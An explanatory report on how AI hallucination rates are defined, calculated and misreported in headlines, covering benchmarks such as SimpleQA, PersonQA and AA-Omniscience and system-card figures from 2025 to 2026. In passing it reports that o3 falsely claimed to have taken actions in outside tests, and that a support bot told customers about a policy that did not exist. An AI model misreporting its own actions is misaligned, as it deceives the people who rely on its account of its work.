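# Single-benchmark headlines and public understanding of AI reliability trends

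## What a hallucination rate is and what a headline claims

Since 2025, news stories have said, in these or similar words, that "AI hallucinations are getting worse". A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, presents as true. Examples include an invented court case and a wrong birthday. Companies, universities and testing firms give these models sets of questions, count the responses that contain hallucinations, and publish the share as a "hallucination rate". Journalists then use these rates to make claims about AI.

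Whether it is true that AI hallucinations are getting worse depends on which models, tasks, kind of error and period the writer means. The Week's *AI hallucinations are getting worse* described a worsening in the newest "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, and noted that hallucinations had been easing until then. The Star's *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, drew on tests of two different tasks, answering factual questions from memory and summarising a news article. Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* reported that Stanford researchers had found that the newest models almost never invent references any more but flatter users more than before.

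Whether hallucination rates appear to be rising or falling can depend on the period chosen. *AI幻覺問題真的解決了嗎* (張, 2026) puts the "overall" hallucination rate of language models at 38% in 2021 and 8.2% in 2026, without naming a test, and adds that the fall was uneven across uses. A rise among a few reasoning models in early 2025 is compatible with a long decline before and after it, so "getting worse" and "getting better" can both be defensible claims when they specify details such as the period and the models covered.

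### Benchmarks, graders and the two meanings of the word

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. *Introducing SimpleQA* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. OpenAI hired people to write the questions and kept a question only if a second person, working independently, arrived at the same answer.

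Another language model compares each response with the reference answer and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, when the question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, "Wout Weghorst" is correct. A response that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may also have scored is incorrect, because the added claim contradicts the reference answer even though it is hedged. If the model replies that it does not know, or tells the user to look up the answer online, the response is graded as not attempted.

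Graders make mistakes, and so do the people who write the reference answers. OpenAI had a third person answer 1,000 of the SimpleQA questions and estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the dataset is faulty. Graders that only compare strings of text are cruder. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that a match can fail because the reference list lacks a valid answer, so a failed match does not by itself establish a hallucination. In *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of how well healthcare assistants remember a patient's information, the software detects abstentions by searching for stock phrases. It would presumably count a model that declined in unusual words as having hallucinated.

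SimpleQA tests recall. The model answers without documents or search, and the grader checks the answer against the facts. Hallucination here means a false statement about the world. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way, for "confident, plausible falsehoods".

The other meaning is older. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces it to machine translation research, where a hallucination was output unrelated to the text being translated. Summarisation researchers then used the word for anything in a summary that the original document does not support. Source-based tests, which check a model's output against a supplied or retrieved text, use this meaning.

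*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the meanings of "hallucination" conflict. A user gives the model a document in which the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris. The answer is true, but it is a hallucination in the source-based sense because it contradicts the document. If the model had answered Mars, it would have passed a source-based test but failed a fact-check.

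The two meanings often coincide. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, imagines an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claiming that the regulator rejected it. That claim is both false and unsupported by the article. But claims that fit only one of the meanings are common enough that test designers need a rule for them. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) counts a true statement in a summary or document-based answer as hallucinated if the supplied context does not support it.

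Bang and colleagues would narrow "hallucination" further, to conflicts with the user's input or with the model's training data. On their view, if a model names Tokyo as the latest Summer Games because its training data ends in September 2023, it is out of date but has not hallucinated. A recall test with an up-to-date answer key would still mark it wrong. Liu and colleagues, who propose one definition to cover every case, ask what is being measured when someone claims to have cut hallucinations by 40%. They point out that a model might get better at summarizing faithfully while getting worse on facts.

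### Three denominators

Even with the definition settled, the same answers can yield very different rates. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, gets 60 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Its hallucination rate depends on the denominator, the set over which the tester takes the rate:

- over all questions: wrong ÷ (right + wrong + declined) = 20 ÷ 100 = 20%
- over attempted questions: wrong ÷ (right + wrong) = 20 ÷ 80 = 25%
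- over questions not answered correctly: wrong ÷ (wrong + declined) = 20 ÷ 40 = 50%

All three figures are correct. Someone who wants to know how often a question of this sort will get a false answer needs the 20%. The 25% is more useful to a person who already has an answer and wonders whether to believe it. When the model doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one 50% of the time and declines to answer the rest of the time.

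Published hallucination rates use different denominators. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) divides errors by all questions. Bang and colleagues divide by attempted questions in their short-answer test, as does *KGHaluBench* (2026) for one of its two hallucination rates. *MedMemoryBench* divides by the questions not answered correctly. AA-Omniscience, a recall test from the independent firm Artificial Analysis, does the same, with an allowance for partly correct answers.

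The results OpenAI reported on SimpleQA show how much the choice matters. Its model gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of questions correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and declined 1%. OpenAI published these figures as percentages of all questions, and the other rows are calculated from the same results.

| Denominator | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
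|---|---|---|
| All questions | 26% | 75% |
| Attempted questions | 54% | 76% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

The newer model does better on every measure. The older model's rate is nearly three times as high over all questions but only about 1.4 times as high over attempted questions, because much of the newer model's advantage comes from declining to answer.

A rate over the questions not answered correctly can also rise when a model improves. Suppose the model in the invented example learns the answers to the 20 questions it used to decline, so that it now gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Its rate stays at 20% over all questions, falls from 25% to 20% over attempted questions, and rises from 50% to 100% over questions not answered correctly. A reporter who had only the last figure could write that the model's hallucination rate had doubled, although it gives the same number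 of false answers as before and 20 more correct ones.

Reporters sometimes omit the denominator of a hallucination rate. In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) wrote that the Google model hallucinates "4.2% of the time". The figure comes from AA-Omniscience, so it applies only to questions the model failed to answer correctly. Voss also reports that the model answers at least 45% of the questions correctly. That leaves at most 55 in every 100, and 4.2% of 55 is about 2.3, so the model gives false answers to at most about 2.3% of all questions. A reader who took "of the time" to mean all the questions would overestimate the model's false answers by a factor of at least 1.8.

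### Levels, rankings and trends

A writer can use a test result to claim a level ("this model hallucinates 4% of the time"), a ranking ("this model hallucinates less than that one") or a trend ("models hallucinate more than they used to"). These claims need different evidence, and a result that supports one may do little to support the others.

To report a level of hallucination, a writer has to name the test and the denominator. If the claim is about ordinary use, the test questions also have to resemble those people ordinarily ask. SimpleQA's questions differ by design, since OpenAI included most of them only if they had made GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate. A high rate on such questions is therefore expected, and it doesn't show how often a chatbot errs over a day's work. The level also depends on the task mix, meaning the proportions of different kinds and difficulties of task. Bang and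 colleagues built questions from Wikipedia pages of varying prominence and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet tended to hallucinate more on the obscure ones. Adding obscure pages to the test would raise those models' rates even if the models stayed the same.

A ranking of models can hold even if the questions are unrepresentative, provided that every model gets the same questions and instructions and is scored with the same grader and denominator. The gap between two models also has to exceed the variation between repeated runs of one model, a condition that Bang and colleagues set for any hallucination benchmark. In their short-answer test, results varied by about one percentage point over three runs, so variation between runs would not explain a ten-point gap.

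A ranking of models can depend on the denominator. Among the questions each model attempted, GPT-4o hallucinated on 45% and Claude 3 Sonnet on 56%, so GPT-4o ranks ahead. But GPT-4o declined only 4% of the questions, while Claude 3 Sonnet declined 57%. Over all questions, the rates are about 43% for GPT-4o and 24% for Claude 3 Sonnet, which reverses the order. Headlines seldom state which denominator was used. A ranking also does not necessarily carry over to another test. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) sorted models into more and less reliable groups and cautioned against assuming that the groups would hold on questions of different difficulty.

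A trend claim, a statement that reliability is rising or falling over time, needs the most evidence. It requires giving the same test, marked in the same way, to comparable models from different dates, such as a company's best model in each year rather than its best in one year and a small, cheap one in another. A change in the questions, the grader or the instructions causes a series break, after which old and new scores no longer belong on one line. Artificial Analysis made such a change when it removed questions that had become too easy. Most models scored lower on the new version, so plotting the old and new scores together would have shown a false decline in reliability. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* attributes the lower scores to the change in the dataset, not to any decline in the models.

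Many reports of a trend rest on a company's new model doing worse, or better, than the one before it. This comparison ranks two models, and it starts to become evidence about AI in general only when scores for several generations, or for several companies' models, move in the same direction on an unchanged test. The fall from 38% to 8.2% that 張 reported needs this kind of support even though it is reassuring, because a single "overall" rate for five years of models would require one test that covered them all.

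### Reliability beyond the rate

A model that declined every question would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. Reliability involves more than avoiding false statements. Another measurable part of it is consistency, which is whether a model gives the same answer when asked the same question again. OpenAI tested this by asking its models each SimpleQA question 100 times, and found that the answers a model gave most often were also the most likely to be right.

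Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model is correct on 75% of the answers to which it assigns 75% confidence. The models that OpenAI tested in 2024 fell well short of this and consistently overstated their confidence. For a user, this can matter as much as the hallucination rate. A model that makes fewer errors but states them all with complete confidence may do more harm than one that makes more errors but flags them, because flagged errors are easy to check. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) raised this worry, granting that AI tools "might be hallucinating less" but arguing that people are less likely to catch mistakes as their trust grows.

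Hallucination rates can also be measured in real use, where people ask for long answers and the model can often search the web. OpenAI left open whether models that are good at short factual answers are also good at long, fact-filled ones. Long answers also bring back the problem of what to count, since one response may contain many claims. On a sample of real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on, OpenAI found that 12.7% of the claims made by its o3 model were incorrect, and that 22.0% of o3's responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. o3's rate was a little under three times that of gpt-5-thinking when counting claims, but more than four and a half times as high when counting responses.

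## A company's own test: the 2025 reports that hallucinations were getting worse

The reports that hallucinations were getting worse started from a few lines in an OpenAI "system card", a document the company publishes with each major model to describe the model and its safety tests. In the card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, published on 16 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) gave hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini on a test called PersonQA. Its older reasoning model, o1, had a rate of 16%.

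OpenAI uses PersonQA, a set of questions about people paired with publicly available facts, to provoke hallucinations. The models answer from memory, and OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a web page that collects such results, says that web browsing would probably improve some scores. Nobody outside the company could inspect the questions, and Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, could find no details of the test beyond the card's short description. Outsiders therefore could not tell how obscure the people were or how often the grader made mistakes.

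The technology site TechCrunch was the first to report the figures, according to Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors*. By 21 April, Willison had written of "dozens of headlines" and doubted that the result was interesting enough to deserve them. The card contained only PersonQA results at that point, and OpenAI later added results from SimpleQA.

On 5 May, The New York Times' *A.I. Is Getting More Powerful, but Its Hallucinations Are Getting Worse* (2025) turned the result into a claim about the whole field. The article, which The Star reprinted, said that the newest reasoning systems from companies including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek "are generating more errors, not fewer". The headline did not limit the claim to reasoning systems. Other outlets then retold the story, including PC Gamer in *ChatGPT's hallucination problem is getting worse according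 to OpenAI's own tests*.

### How much of the rise came from answering more

OpenAI gave a partial explanation in the card, writing that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which leads to more correct claims as well as more false ones. This explanation can be checked against the accuracy figures in the same table, where o1 answered 47% of the questions correctly, o3 59% and o4-mini 36%.

The accuracy and hallucination rates must be shares of all questions, although OpenAI describes PersonQA as measuring "accuracy on attempted answers". If they were shares of attempted answers, they would add up to 100%, but for o1 they add up to 63%. The remaining 37% is presumably abstentions. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) supports this reading, since it defines the hallucination rate on the same test by whether the model answered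 the question incorrectly.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined (remainder) | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

So o1 declined more than a third of the questions and o3 fewer than a tenth. If o3 had still attempted 92 of every 100 questions but got only 25% of its answers wrong, as o1 did, it would have made about 23 errors, against 16 for o1. On this count, answering more questions explains about 7 points of the 17-point rise, and a higher error rate among the answers explains the other 10. Changing the error rate first and the number of attempts second reverses the split, to about 10 points for answering more and 7 for the error rate. Either way, fewer abstentions account for roughly half of the rise.

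The other half doesn't show that o3 knew less than o1. For every 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 did, and it got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. The questions o1 declined were probably harder. If o3 did exactly as well as o1 on the questions o1 attempted, its higher error share came entirely from the extra 29, of which it got 59% wrong. But o3 may also have made mistakes on questions that o1 answered correctly. OpenAI published only totals, and we would need question-by-question results to tell these explanations apart.

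Whether o3 was a worse model for questions about people depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. It gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones, so it was better only if a wrong answer does less than about 70% as much harm as a right answer does good. That might be true in a pub quiz, but it would not be true when checking a job applicant.

Sanders, an AI researcher who disputed the Times article in Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), argued that o3 hallucinates more because "it's going to take more swings at the plate". More attempts could explain about half of the rise in o3's hallucinations. They don't explain the result for o4-mini, which attempted fewer questions than o3 and got more than half of its attempts wrong. OpenAI attributed that result to o4-mini's size, since smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more.

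### The case for the headline

The error rate rose from o1 to o3 whichever denominator is used. It doubled as a share of all questions, rose from 25% to 36% of attempted questions, and rose from 30% to 80% of questions not answered correctly. The rate on SimpleQA also rose, from 44% to 51%, although OpenAI called that effect minor. The company wrote that it needed more research to understand the cause. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila told the Times that hallucinations are "not inherently more prevalent in reasoning models", but accepted that the rates for o3 and o4-mini were higher.

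The result also held for comparisons with models other than o1. TechSpot, citing TechCrunch, reported that the new models hallucinated more than o1, o1-mini, o3-mini and the general-purpose GPT-4o, after years in which each generation of OpenAI's models had improved a little.

Outside tests also found problems. Futurism relayed TechCrunch's account of tests by the research lab Transluce, in which o3 falsely claimed to have taken actions. OpenAI later acknowledged the same fault. The Times also cited Vectara, a company that measures how faithfully models summarise news articles. In its test, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had a hallucination rate of 14.3%, while the rates for leading models had earlier fallen to 1% or 2%.

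A reporter in May 2025 thus had a developer's recall tests and an outsider's summarisation test, and both showed higher hallucination rates for several recent reasoning models. "OpenAI's new reasoning models make more factual errors than the ones they replace" would have been a fair headline, at least for recall.

### Other companies and other tasks

The headline was much broader, and parts of the article didn't support it. The Times named Google among the companies whose reasoning models were getting worse but gave no figure for a Google reasoning model. The article opened with a support bot for the programming tool Cursor, which had told customers about a policy that didn't exist. The incident shows that hallucinations can drive away a company's customers, but it doesn't show whether they are becoming more common, because the article doesn't compare the bot with an earlier one. Near the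 top, the Times also wrote that rates reached 79% "on one test", which was the result for o4-mini, a small model, on SimpleQA's deliberately hard questions.

The tests also covered only part of what people do with these models. In ChatGPT, o3 could search the web, but PersonQA tested it without search. On ChatGPT prompts with search switched on, o3 got 12.7% of its claims wrong and GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, got 12.9% wrong, according to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. A slightly larger share of o3's responses contained a major error, at 22.0% against 20.6% for GPT-4o. Those rates are high, but they don't show that reasoning models are much less accurate than ordinary ones.

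OpenAI also asked models, including o3, for long answers such as biographies of notable people, a subject close to PersonQA's. In OpenAI's chart of the results, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, no model has more than 5.7% of its claims wrong. The 33% therefore can't be read as the chance that something o3 wrote about a person was false. The chart doesn't show that search cut o3's rate from 33% to under 6%, because the 33% is a share of questions and the chart measures a share of claims.

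When OpenAI opened its evaluations hub in May 2025, eWeek found that hallucination rates on PersonQA ranged from 13% to 52% even among the company's own models. A writer who compared models from opposite ends of that range could have reported either a sharp decline or a sharp improvement in reliability.

### GPT-5 and the favourable headlines

Three months after the Times article, OpenAI released GPT-5 and reported large reductions in hallucination. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) tested models with search enabled on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and used another language model with web access to look for factual errors in the answers. People who independently checked the claims extracted from those answers agreed with this grader 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did. Disagreement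 on a quarter of the claims makes the absolute rates uncertain, but it matters less for comparing two models, provided the grader is equally strict with both.

The share of false claims on these prompts was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, the model it replaced, and 26% lower for gpt-5-main, the faster model that handles most questions, than for GPT-4o. The share of responses with a major error was 78% lower for gpt-5-thinking and 44% lower for gpt-5-main. A model can lower these figures by making fewer claims, and both GPT-5 models did make slightly fewer. The average number of correct claims per response fell from 7.7 with o3 to 7.2 with gpt-5-thinking, and from 6.8 with GPT-4o to 5.9 with gpt-5-main, but these drops are far too small to account for the fall in errors.

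On SimpleQA without web access, the improvement was much smaller, with the hallucination rate falling from 46% for o3 to 40% for gpt-5-thinking, a relative reduction of 13%. On the long-answer tests, OpenAI reported more than five times fewer errors, with o3 grading both its own answers and its successor's. A headline writer comparing the same two models could therefore truthfully report a reduction of 13%, 65%, 78% or over 80%. In the spring, journalists had a similar choice between PersonQA, where the rate doubled, and SimpleQA, where it rose by about a sixth.

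The GPT-5 card's section on hallucinations omitted PersonQA, the test behind the spring's headlines, so readers of the card could not tell whether the 33% rate had fallen. OpenAI still used the test and published PersonQA results for its open models that October. Readers also had to be careful with SimpleQA, because OpenAI reported o3's rate as 51% in April and 46% in August, explaining that comparison values come from the latest versions of its models. Comparing GPT-5's August figure with o3's April figure would have shown an 11-point improvement, nearly twice the 6 points in the August table.

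Some of the favourable coverage attributed the improvement to OpenAI. *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) did so in its headline and gave the rates for both models, but it described the 9.6% of claims that gpt-5-main got wrong as "roughly one in 10 responses". The card reports a separate figure for responses, 11.6%, which counts only those with a major error. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5 Is Here*, which announced that OpenAI had "delivered", used the response rates to illustrate the 26% and 65% reductions in the rate of incorrect claims. The response rates it gave, 11.6% against 20.6% and 4.8% against 22%, are reductions of 44% and 78%.

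Even with the right units, these results, like the PersonQA result, covered only OpenAI's models. Not every later update lowered the hallucination rate. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives ChatGPT's default model a SimpleQA hallucination rate of 49% for the August 2025 version and 52% for the October version, an update aimed at conversations with people in distress.

Personal experience was also a poor guide, because one user's impressions can't establish how often a model hallucinates. When GPT-5 came out, Willison had not noticed any hallucinations in it, but he had not noticed any recently in o3 either.

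### The later system cards

OpenAI kept reporting progress after GPT-5, on tests that kept changing. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) compared GPT-5.2 Thinking with its predecessors on prompts representative of ChatGPT use and described it as "on par with (or slightly better)." With search on, the hallucination rate was below 1% in each of five fields, including law, finance and current events.

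A blog post, *GPT‑5.2* (2025), repeated figures from the news site Mashable: 10.9% for GPT-5.2, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 and 16.8% for GPT-5. These imply a fall of about a third since GPT-5, a better result than "on par" suggests. But comparing figures across system cards can be misleading. In August, OpenAI had reported that 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses contained a major error. A reader who compared that with the 10.9% for GPT-5.2 would conclude that the rate had more than doubled, although GPT-5.2 had the lower rate when OpenAI tested the two models together. Different prompts, a stricter grader or answers written without search could each produce such a gap.

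By 2026 OpenAI was reporting results on prompts it had chosen for their difficulty. Peters's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations users had flagged for errors. The full headline adds "on high-stakes prompts", so it names both the source and the task. In the same month Axios ran its article on AI being wrong "more confidently than ever", which could be true even if AI was making fewer errors.

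OpenAI reported in *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of prompts: factual questions like those people ask ChatGPT, conversations that users had flagged, and high-stakes questions. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna improved by over 60% on the high-stakes set and by about 30% on the others. OpenAI warned that the rates do not reflect how often ChatGPT hallucinates in practice.

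Testing on flagged conversations can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two models each make errors on 10% of prompts, but on different prompts. If users flag the old model's errors and the company tests both models on those conversations, the old model will fail most of them and the new one only about 10%. The new model will seem far more reliable even though the two are equally good. This can't explain all of Sol's improvement, since Sol did about as well on the set that OpenAI had chosen for factual content, without regard to past failures.

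A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provided no such second set to check against. It covers factuality only on conversations in which users had flagged an error, and measures whether the model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI reported that Astra made "substantially fewer" errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. How much the selection favoured Astra depends on which earlier models produced the flagged conversations, and the card identifies them only as "prior models". The first measure is the better guide, because a model that replaced old errors with new ones would still do well on the second.

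OpenAI gave factuality less prominence in its next release. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, and the launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, has sections on professional work, computer use, coding, cybersecurity and safety, but none on factuality. This is not evidence that factuality declined, but it does mean that the announcement gave reporters no new hallucination rate to put in a headline.

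### Weighing a company's results about itself

OpenAI chooses which tests to run, which results to publish and when to replace a test. It acknowledges that its evaluations hub contains "a subset" of its safety results and that it replaces tests once its models score too well for the results to distinguish between them. That is a sensible reason to retire a test, but a run of good results may still partly reflect which tests OpenAI chose to report. The hub was supposed to help with this. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* reported that the hub would be updated over time, whereas system cards describe a model only at launch.

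The PersonQA result is more credible than most because OpenAI published it and had no commercial reason to exaggerate o3's errors. The company's favourable results deserve more caution, but they are still useful. OpenAI can test its models on prompts that resemble real conversations, which outsiders rarely see, and when it runs two models on the same prompts with the same grader, the comparison is informative even if the absolute rates are not. Most of these comparisons from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra favoured the newer model. This is reasonable evidence that OpenAI's models improved on the kinds of prompts it tested, but weak evidence of how large the improvement was.

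Companies also make mistakes when they run tests. In September 2026 OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because it had misconfigured the original run. HealthBench is public, so outsiders can check scores by running the test themselves. They could not do this for OpenAI's PersonQA results, including the 16% and 33% figures.

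## Tests of recall from memory: AA-Omniscience

Like PersonQA and SimpleQA, AA-Omniscience is a recall test. Unlike PersonQA, it covers models from all the major developers, and Artificial Analysis publishes a sample of its questions. Artificial Analysis also publishes the instructions it gives to the models and the grader. Reporters often quote the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate when a new model comes out.

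### How the test works

An AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the original 6,000 questions from authoritative publications and official documentation. The questions cover 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues, who designed the test, had the agent rewrite ambiguous questions and discard those it could not repair. For example, the agent narrowed a question about remoteness of damage in contract law to a 2020 Privy Council case, because several court cases deal with the subject. It discarded a question about when the documentation for Python 3.13 last changed, because the question tested knowledge of a web page rather than of the programming language.

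Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they tested each one on models from many companies to make sure the set was hard. Low scores at launch therefore partly reflect the choice of questions. That choice may also make later models look slightly better by comparison, because if a question was kept because the models of 2025 failed it, it puts those models at a disadvantage but not their successors. Newer training data gives later models little help, since fewer than 2% of the original questions first became answerable in 2025.

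The prompt names the topic and tells the model to give only the answer, or to say so if it does not know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Few people include such an instruction when they ask a chatbot a question. The test therefore measures how well a model declines to answer when asked to, and the same model may guess more often in ordinary conversation.

As in SimpleQA, another language model grades each response, but here it can also mark one as partly correct. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A response of "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a response that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

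Some of the grading rules are debatable. If the reference answer is version 1.5.0 of a software library, "1.5" is graded incorrect and so counts as a hallucination. If the reference answer is a profit of 28 million dollars, "28.1 million" is graded only partly correct, because it gives more detail than the reference. Yet under the same instructions, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference is 100 million. Two graders could follow these rules and still disagree, which matters because Artificial Analysis has since changed the grader twice.

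### Accuracy, net score and hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis calculates three main figures from the verdicts. If *c* is the number of correct answers, *p* partly correct, *i* incorrect and *a* not attempted, then:

- accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

The net score, which Artificial Analysis originally called the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so it runs from −100 to 100. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy therefore gives the percentage of questions the model got wrong. Multiplying the hallucination rate by the percentage of questions the model did not get right gives the same figure.

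The table does this for four models from the November 2025 launch. The first two columns of figures are published results, and the others are calculated from them.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers either right or wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% | about 0 |
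| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% | −6 |

GPT-5 gave false answers to about 49% of the questions, not 81%. That is still a lot, and the model had been told to decline when it didn't know. Grok 4 got as many questions right and about 10 fewer wrong in every 100, so a table showing only accuracy would have made the two models look equal.

In their launch announcement, Jackson and colleagues reported that Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, less than a third of GPT-5's. Haiku's rate was low because it often declined to answer. When it did answer, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5 (58% against 56%). Haiku is therefore the better choice for someone who wants a model that will decline when it can't recall an answer and then search the web, but the answers it does give are no more trustworthy than GPT-5's.

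The announcement opened with the finding that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly, meaning that only three had a net score above zero. Further down, it added that this applied to difficult questions, which matters because the same models could all have scored well above zero on easier ones. The overall ranking also hid differences between fields. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics.

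### Why wrong answers cost points

Jackson and colleagues took the case for penalising wrong answers from a 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues. *Why language models hallucinate* argues that some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern, so a model that met one only once in its training data will often get it wrong. Later training could teach the model to decline instead, but most benchmarks discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that is 20% sure of an answer averages 0.2 points by guessing and nothing by declining. Developers who pick the version of a model with the highest accuracy will therefore tend to pick one that guesses.

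If a wrong answer loses *k* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k* ÷ (1 + *k*). The net score sets *k* at 1, so a model gains on average from answering only when its answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

OpenAI gave SimpleQA a more lenient summary score, an F-score equal to twice the number of right answers divided by the total number of questions plus the number attempted. On average, a guess raises this score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. With 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 abstentions, the F-score is 0.67, so a guess helps if it has more than a 33% chance of being right.

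Kalai and colleagues also wanted tests to state the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions, so that a model can calculate the confidence level above which it should answer. The AA-Omniscience instructions state only that declining is better than a wrong answer. A model that answers at 40% confidence loses points on average, but the instructions don't give the threshold it would need to avoid this.

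The size of the penalty is a matter of judgement, and it can change the ranking. Jackson and colleagues suggested that a future version might deduct half a point for a wrong answer instead of a full point. On the launch results, that would move GPT-5 from −10 to about 14 and Claude 4.5 Haiku from −6 to about 5, putting GPT-5 ahead. The two models tie when the deduction is about 0.83 points. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledged that, under the full penalty, a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth out of the 36 models at launch.

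The incentive Kalai and colleagues describe is real but may not be the main reason models guess. Developers may also find that users prefer an answer to an admission of ignorance, and a model can decline the right questions only if it can identify those it would get wrong. Since January 2026 Artificial Analysis has counted AA-Omniscience towards its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted overall ranking, so guessing now loses a model points there. The most accurate models still guess often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy on the test, with a hallucination rate of 59%.

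### When a better model has a higher rate

An update can improve a model's net score while worsening its hallucination rate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a net score 7 points higher than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also had a higher net score than its predecessor, at 33 against 16 on the leaderboard of Jackson and colleagues, but its hallucination rate fell by 38 points, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. A reporter who looked only at the hallucination rate would have concluded that Opus 5 was worse than its predecessor and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was much better, even though both had higher net scores.

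A large rise in the hallucination rate can reflect a small rise in errors, as it did for Claude Fable 5.1. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the model had the highest accuracy it had yet measured, 67.2% against 65.4% for Fable 5, and a hallucination rate of 72.6% against 63.6%. Multiplying each hallucination rate by the share of questions the model did not answer correctly shows that Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to 23.8% of all questions and Fable 5 to 22.0%. The newer model therefore got 1.8 more questions right and 1.8 more wrong in every 100, so the net scores were level. The headline "Anthropic's new model hallucinates more" would have been accurate, but a reader would be unlikely to guess that a nine-point rise meant fewer than two extra errors per 100 questions.

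By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis leaderboard with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The highest net score at launch was 4.8. The difference between the model's accuracy and net score implies that it answered about 12% of all questions incorrectly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it did not get right, was therefore about 57%, although rounding in the published figures allows a range of 51% to 63%.

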